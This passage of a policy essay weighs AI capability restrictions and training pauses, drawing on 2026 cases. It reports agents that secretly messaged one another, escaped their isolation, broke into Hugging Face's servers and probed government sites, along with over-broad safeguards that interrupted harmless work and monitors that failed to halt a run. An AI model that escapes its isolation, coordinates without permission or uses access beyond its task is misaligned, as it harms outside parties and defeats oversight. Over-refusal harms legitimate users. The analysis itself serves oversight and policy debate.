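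| Vetted access | The developer lifts some blocks for people whose identity and work it has checked | The same answers, unless the user qualifies |
| Delayed release | A few organisations get the model first | Some weeks or months of use |
| Withheld weights | The model runs only on computers that the developer controls or approves | The freedom to modify the model and run it privately |

The first three forms depend on the fourth. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users or improve the safeguards.

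### Two releases in September 2026

No authority had to approve either GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so their developers chose the restrictions themselves. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level of its own cybersecurity scale, its first model to reach that level. At that level a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In expert tests, Astra did this with a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

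OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version reviews code for security and writes patches, but refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that a flaw can be used. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later through its Daybreak Blue programme. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. Refusal alone is therefore not enough, so OpenAI also uses classifiers, monitoring and stricter limits for suspicious accounts.

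Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. If a user asks it to write an exploit, test a network by attacking it, or help with research and development in the life sciences, the system passes the request to a weaker model. Mythos 5.1 answers more of these requests for people whom Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic gave access to life scientists first and promised it to security specialists "in the near future".

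The two companies set their public limits at nearly the same point, the writing of exploits, but rated the danger differently. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* puts Mythos 5.1 in the lower cyber risk category of the company's framework. Because the companies use different scales, outsiders cannot tell from the ratings which model is more dangerous.

### What a few months can buy

A restriction protects people only while attackers cannot get the same ability elsewhere. The most likely other source is an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January, based on an index of general capability. In July, AISI reported that two leading Chinese open models were 4 to 7 months behind in cyber skills, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. One of them, GLM-5.2, came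 out in June 2026. It matched a closed model from February on short tasks, but on long simulated attacks it matched only a model from November 2025. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI (2026), also judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of the February model.

These results do not show how soon open models will match Astra. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in two closed models from April 2026, and it does not claim that open models will make similar jumps on the same schedule. In a later joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that another open model, Kimi K3, performed significantly below the newest closed models. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

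If a restriction delays attackers' access to a model by only a few months, its value depends on what defenders do in that time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model can find 1,000 flaws in widely used software and helps defenders repair 200 a month. Each unrepaired flaw costs the public €1 million for every month in which attackers can use it. If everyone gets the model on the same day, the repairs take five months and the damage is €2.5 billion. If defenders get it four months earlier, only 200 flaws are left when attackers get it, and the damage is €100 million.

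More generally, if all the repairs take *T* months and the head start lasts *L* months, the share of the damage that remains is (1 − *L*/*T*)², or zero if *L* is at least *T*.

| Time needed for all repairs | Damage left after a 4-month head start | Damage left after a 7-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 4% | 0% |
| 12 months | 44% | 17% |
| 50 months | 85% | 74% |

A four-month head start may be enough for a browser that updates itself overnight, but it does little for hospital equipment that technicians have to patch by hand. Defenders also need access to the model during those months. If a developer takes three months to vet them, their head start shrinks to one month, and 64 per cent of the damage remains even when repairs take only five months. If they never get access, the full €2.5 billion of damage still occurs, four months later. The suitability of a cyber restriction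 therefore depends largely on vetted access, and a developer that admits only a handful of testers wastes part of the delay.

However, the benefit can recur. If developers restrict each new model at first and open models stay four months behind, attackers will always work with older tools than defenders.

Restrictions might even lengthen the lag. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weak cyber results could be a sign that it was distilled from a stronger model. A distilled model can't learn from answers that the stronger model refuses to give. Nobody has established that this explains the results, but if it does, developers have another reason to restrict dangerous answers.

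AISI warns against applying its cyber findings to other abilities. Even if the lag in biology were also four months, it would probably give less protection, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer than patching a browser.

### Defenders and researchers who lose access

Security specialists often need to do what an attacker does, since writing an exploit is a good way to check whether a flaw is dangerous. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to create "more friction than we ultimately intend" and warned that they might interrupt defensive work, or even long tasks unrelated to security. If defenders leave a hospital's flaws unfixed because they have lost their best tool, the restriction contributes to the harm it was meant to prevent, which would be a reason against it under Steel's consistency requirement.

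A restriction can also fail the necessity test by being too broad. When Anthropic launched the first Fable model in June 2026, it set the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model quickly. Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions. If one session in 10,000 were malicious, a rate of 5 per cent would mean interrupting about 500 harmless sessions for each malicious one caught.

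By August Anthropic had narrowed the biology safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests the system handed biology questions to a weaker model about 85 per cent less often. If the new safeguards stop misuse as well as the old ones did, the old ones blocked far more than they needed to. But the narrower version did not exist in June, and under trade law a less restrictive alternative counts only if it is reasonably available. Anthropic could have held the model back for two more months, which would have restricted everyone. It seems fair to start with a broad restriction if the developer then works to narrow it.

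Safeguards sometimes interrupt users less because the developer has relaxed the limit on what a model may do. Anthropic says that users of its coding tool should see about 60 per cent fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards in Fable 5.1 than in Fable 5, partly because it now lets the public search for flaws with the model. By contrast, Anthropic admitted that an earlier, stricter classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

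Anthropic has one milder option that avoids vetting individuals. Any company on its enterprise plan can buy Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan the customer's code and suggest patches. The customer gets the patches but cannot direct the model to carry out an attack. Claude Security cannot entirely replace vetted access, because it does not help specialists whose job is to attack a network with the owner's permission.

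Vetting may also be discriminatory. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was open only to organisations in the United States, though a German hospital may run the same software as an American one and face the same attackers. Anthropic was working with the US government on the programme and may have found American applicants easier to check, which would justify the difference in treatment for a short time. It said it was trying to admit foreign partners as quickly as possible.

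A company's commercial interests may influence whom it allows to use its models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI therefore has a reason to prefer a large bank to the volunteers who maintain free software the bank relies on, even if the volunteers could protect more people. Published access criteria and a right of appeal would make such a preference easier to detect.

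Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had put hidden safeguards on Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models. AI researchers objected, including safety experts who usually agree with the company. Anthropic then made the limits visible and admitted that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Hiding a restriction defeats the necessity test, because people can't propose a milder alternative to a limit they don't know about. Researchers may also mistake the weakened answers for the model's best work.

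### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

OpenAI could directly observe Astra turning flaws into working attacks. The evidence for restrictions in biology is less direct, because someone who gets good advice from a model still has to carry it out in a laboratory. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments, but this does not show that a beginner with such a model can do the laboratory work.

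In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6 per cent).

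The models may still have helped novices. With only nine successes in total, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

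To see what this range means for a restriction, suppose ten groups a year try to make a dangerous virus, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding without AI, and a success would cost $1 trillion. If AI help multiplied their chances by 1.4, a restriction that removed it would be worth about $400 million a year. At the top of the range, it would be worth about $1.6 billion a year. At the bottom, AI would lower the groups' chances, so the restriction would increase the risk. An authority could not use this calculation to set a limit, because the trial did not measure the success of a whole attack and the other figures are guesses. The evidence is still strong enough to support a cheap restriction, but too weak to justify heavy losses to medical research.

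Anthropic's restrictions burden people who ask about symptoms or study biology fairly lightly, and researchers who have not yet passed vetting more heavily. The company treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, although it isn't certain of this. It added a second layer of caution by restricting research biology even though it judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Hong and colleagues' result bears only on the judgment about known weapons, because they studied novices.

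The trial also tested models from mid-2025, so it did not measure how much help a model from September 2026 gives. Repeating it with newer models would be a good way to review the restrictions, but the results would arrive late. The first trial ended in August 2025, and the paper is dated February 2026. By then an open model, Kimi K2.5, already scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's general index than OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the leading models of mid-2025. If a developer had waited for the results before restricting such models, anyone could already have downloaded a model of similar general ability.

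## Pauses in AI development

Capability restrictions apply to a model that already exists, whereas a pause holds up the work that would produce the next one. People use the word "pause" for four different things:

| Kind | Who stops | What starts it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company halt | One developer | An incident or a warning sign | The developer's confidence in its repairs |
| Conditional commitment | One developer | A level of danger that the developer named in advance | Safeguards that match the danger |
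| Coordinated slowdown | Nobody entirely, but all leading developers work more slowly | An agreement or a law | Safety research catching up |
| Prohibition | Everyone | A law or treaty | Evidence that the technology is safe |

In March 2023, an open letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he now wants to slow AI development, but he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous ones.

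### Two halts at OpenAI

OpenAI's first halt followed the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some of its agents had been leaving one another messages in an internal software store since May, although they were supposed to work alone. In July the company tested several models on 898 hacking exercises, with fewer safeguards than its public models have. The set included 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had solved before, and 93 per cent of the exercises the agents discussed were among these.

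Stuck agents got onto the internet, looked for solutions elsewhere and broke into Hugging Face's servers, which nobody had asked them to attack. Most of the agents already had the answer that OpenAI's test checked for, so the attack did not improve their scores. One OpenAI team had noticed some of the messages in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what the messages meant.

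OpenAI first stopped research runs in which a model could execute code or reach the internet. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the training stage in which a model learns from rewards) for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. The company cited both the incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

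The second halt followed a smaller escape on 20 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to a public chatbot. The run failed to stop automatically, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the halt to different incidents, in which agents probed government websites. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

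Anthropic at first said its guardrails made a halt like OpenAI's unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But in November it delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no incident prompted the delay. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

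### Promises, a slower race and a ban

A conditional commitment is a promise to stop if certain things happen. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August because its safety framework required it to. Anthropic had earlier promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

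The signatories of the July 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter on a coordinated slowdown asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) counts 1,224 signatories from frontier companies. One signatory, the policy analyst Dean Ball, says in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he has in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate".

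Amodei goes further in his September essay, proposing that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds principles for a law, including a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. The limit might be a 60-to-90-day wait before a powerful new model could help develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait.

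In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be developed safely and strong public support for developing it, and it would not apply to less capable AI. AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories.

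### Whether frontier training meets Steel's conditions

Steel's consistency requirement can be applied to pauses using a version of the precautionary principle that he favours, under which an activity should be restricted if it could lead to a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism.

Amodei describes such a mechanism. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over much of the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Agents have already escaped their isolation, worked together without permission and attacked a company unrelated to their task. The remaining step is greater capability, which frontier training is meant to produce.

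It is less clear whether the harm would be catastrophic. Amodei mentions hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but $500 billion is less than half a per cent of annual world output, and Steel did not consider a more expensive carbon tax catastrophic. By that standard, the damage Amodei quantifies isn't catastrophic either. The harm condition is met only if the attack kills people on a large scale, for instance by shutting down hospitals and power grids, or if people permanently lose control of AI. Amodei expects the damage to grow as capability increases. This is a forecast, but this version of the precautionary principle requires only a plausible mechanism, so frontier training seems to meet both conditions.

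The July agents were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT. A critic could say this suggests that careless testing is more dangerous than training itself. However, the September escape happened during training, after OpenAI had tightened its controls.

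### The harms of pausing

Consistency requires applying the same version of the precautionary principle to the pause itself. Opponents usually argue that a pause could let a less careful rival take the lead, cause a jump in progress when it ends, and delay medical advances.

The first objection, like the case for pausing, relies on the claim that careless training can end in catastrophe, which would apply to a rival's training too. But the rival would be training its model anyway, so the pause adds danger only by letting a careless developer reach a dangerous capability before a careful one has learned to defend against it.

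The risk that a pause lets a reckless rival win the AI race depends on how long the pause lasts. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a company leads by three months, an 11-day halt uses up about an eighth of its lead and a six-week delay nearly half. Neither makes it likely that a reckless rival will win. A conditional commitment to pause has no fixed length, so the company could lose its whole lead if the safeguards took a year to build.

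Anthropic's exception for close races avoids this problem. But if leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart, they will seldom have a significant lead, so the commitment will seldom apply. It lapses when competition is fiercest, which is when companies are most tempted to take risks. Each company can also tell itself that its rivals are less careful. If the rivals are equally careful, losing the lead to them would hurt the company commercially but would not be catastrophic.

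A coordinated slowdown removes this worry only among the companies that take part. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were only months behind in 2026, while Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two". On those figures, China could overtake the United States during the slowdown. Amodei would use export controls on chips to prevent that, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than it looks, because catching up with the frontier is easier than advancing it. This seems plausible if the followers depend on copying, but it would be risky to rely on it for two years.

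A prohibition in one country would very likely fail Steel's requirement, since other countries could continue developing AI while it lasted. Under a worldwide prohibition, the threat would come from a secret project. The case for the prohibition would be stronger than the case against it only if inspectors could detect such a project.

The second harm, a sudden jump, arises because chip makers and researchers keep working while large training runs are on hold. If the training compute available to a developer grows fourfold a year, it would be about 4 per cent higher after a pause of 11 days, about 17 per cent higher after six weeks, four times as high after one year and about 1,000 times as high after five years. The first two increases are smaller than the usual step from one model to the next. The five-year increase would be dangerous if developers used all of it at once, because nobody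 would have studied the models in between. A government could avoid the jump by raising the permitted compute in stages, and growth would probably slow anyway if nobody could use the chips for large training runs. A coordinated slowdown is the least likely to cause a jump, as long as the limit rises steadily and does not expire on a single day.

Delayed cures are harder to classify, but they should be treated as a cost of the pause rather than a harm it causes, like the vaccines that the cost of a carbon tax could have paid for. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die every year, so if a year's pause delayed every cure by a year, it could lead to tens of millions of deaths, which is surely a catastrophe. If those deaths counted as a harm caused by the pause, no precaution would pass, because even an 11-day halt or 11 days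 of ordinary safety testing could lead to more than a million.

Someone who finds that distinction too convenient can choose a graver harm condition instead, such as human extinction. Late cures would not meet it, because people would go on living and dying as they do now. A reckless rival still might, so the rival is the most serious of the three objections. The results for the four kinds are as follows:

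| Kind | Does it pass Steel's requirement? |
|---|---|
| Company halt | Yes, if it lasts days or weeks |
| Conditional commitment | Yes while the developer has a lead to spend, doubtful after that |
| Coordinated slowdown | Probably, if it is shorter than the lead over countries outside it |
| Prohibition | No if one country acts alone, possibly if it is worldwide, open to inspection and lifted in stages |

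### Who takes part, and who can check

A pause that passes Steel's requirement may still do little good. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance that at least one does so is 9.6 per cent, and it falls only to 7.8 per cent if one developer pauses. That pause is still suitable for fixing the developer's own faults, but it cannot protect the public from the other four.

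Each developer would prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but fears stopping alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as moving towards agreement that a slowdown may be necessary, though none can risk slowing down first. Amodei expects legal obstacles to some forms of coordination, so companies may also need government support to agree on limits.

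President Trump has refused to help. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei's first essay with "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out that Trump could veto a law even with a Democratic Congress. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's own delay of a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He seems to accept halts by individual companies but reject coordination between them. That position is consistent if the main danger is one company's bad security, but not if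 it is the race between companies.

Critics also doubt that AI companies should set the pace. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, which could protect a leader's position. This possible conflict of interest is a reason to let governments set the limits, but it does not show that limits are unnecessary.

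Outsiders must also be able to tell whether a company has slowed down. A halt in training is fairly easy to check from inside a company, since a large run occupies thousands of chips. A speed limit on AI research is much harder to check. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, enforcing a limit on risk requires auditors to identify the interactions in which AI is automating research. This can be difficult because a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug may be working on a website or on the next model.

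Six researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, have had access at Anthropic similar to that of employees since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico. Mowshowitz doubts that the companies are giving evaluators everything they promised, because full access would expose trade secrets. The difficulties are even greater between countries. The signatories of the July letter wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the whole frontier (quoted in Fortune, 2026). An agreement to build those tools would therefore be suitable now, while a worldwide prohibition might not be suitable until they exist.

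### Monitoring, withheld releases and waiting periods

Better monitoring is the most obvious milder alternative to a pause. OpenAI calculated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system uses extra computing equal to about 20 per cent of the computing it monitors. A developer with a fixed supply of chips that monitored everything would do about 83 per cent as much work. Losing the equivalent of two months' work a year is a real burden, but a much lighter one than a long pause.

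In September, though, monitoring was not enough. OpenAI's system raised an alert, and the agent's training already penalised what it had done, but the run continued. A short halt was necessary then because the milder measure depended on an automatic stop that had just failed. Once the stop worked, the halt was much harder to defend as necessary.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supports Amodei but does not expect research itself to slow, so he also suggests withholding new models from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding models would protect people against misuse by customers but, like a licence required only for release, would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

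A waiting period is milder than a pause because the developer can keep testing and fixing the new model. If a developer finished a frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by at most 12 per cent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by 50 to 75 per cent. Whether the longer wait is necessary depends on what evaluators could find in the second and third months. Nobody knows yet, but Anthropic's 14-day experiment could provide some evidence.

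The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on risk, enforced by outside assessors, so that a company with better safeguards could move faster. One of its examples is a limit of less than 1 per cent existential risk per month. A company just below this limit would have about an 11 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. Most people would find that far too high, and the assessors would have trouble telling a monthly risk of 1 per cent from one of 3 per cent.

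Supporters of a ban argue that no milder measure is adequate, because no one knows how to control an AI more capable than people. Representative Greg Casar, who proposed a ban with Senator Bernie Sanders, made this argument against Amodei's second essay. If Casar is right, a ban is the only way to reach any acceptable level of protection, as it may be for a contaminant that nobody has identified. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei does not explain why he believes this or how he would find out that he was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if it bound every country, which would separate doubts about enforcement from doubts about stopping at all.

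### The price of a year

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues against long delays. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough. He finds that quite high risks can be worth taking if only the interests of people who already exist are counted. In many of his models, however, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

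About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by more than roughly 0.75 percentage points. If a year of safety research removes a third of the risk, the delay is justified when the risk is 5 per cent, because the risk falls by about 1.7 points, but not when it is 1 per cent, because it falls by only about 0.3 points.

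The assumption that superintelligence would prevent all deaths at once is extreme. Patients would still wait for treatments to be tested and manufactured, so a delay would cause fewer deaths and a much smaller reduction in risk would justify it. Doctors and biologists could also keep using existing models during a pause in training. And counting only people now alive leaves out the future lives that an extinction would prevent. These replies make a delay of a year or two fairly easy to defend if it reduces the risk, but they do not help defend a pause of several decades, during which most people alive today would die.

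### When to start again

OpenAI decided that it would end its September halt only after confirming that it had closed the gap in its network and testing its defences further. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of agents try to break out of their isolated environments. The agents found new ways onto the internet, which OpenAI closed before it resumed training. It also decided never to resume training the model that had escaped.

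These conditions are better than a fixed date, because the company could not meet them just by waiting. But OpenAI wrote them, ran the tests and judged the results. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in October, the company told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two organisations had not verified the fixes. Sydney von Arx, founder of the safety organisation Nightingale, had asked in Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) whether the company would only patch the problem or find its root cause. Closing the gap stopped agents from using that route but did not show why they were looking for one.

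OpenAI's conditions for its largest run came closer to addressing that question. In August it said it would first train smaller models and look for more evidence of alignment, an approach similar to the staged trials researchers can use for a banned product. But a small model may behave well because it lacks the ability to do anything else.

*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers that find dangerous capabilities pause, and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. It describes four versions of the scheme, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to run tests and stop if a model fails. In one of the intermediate versions, a single auditor tests several developers' models. Companies would then no longer evaluate their own models, and a developer would not restart early because it suspected that a rival had lower standards.

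The superintelligence statement sets the most demanding and vaguest conditions. "Broad scientific consensus" could mean 70 per cent of researchers or 95 per cent, and the statement does not name any experiment that would persuade them. The prohibition could therefore last indefinitely, even if safety research went well. Scientists could still legally do that research on models below the prohibited level. A law based on the statement would need to specify who judges whether a consensus exists and which results count towards it.
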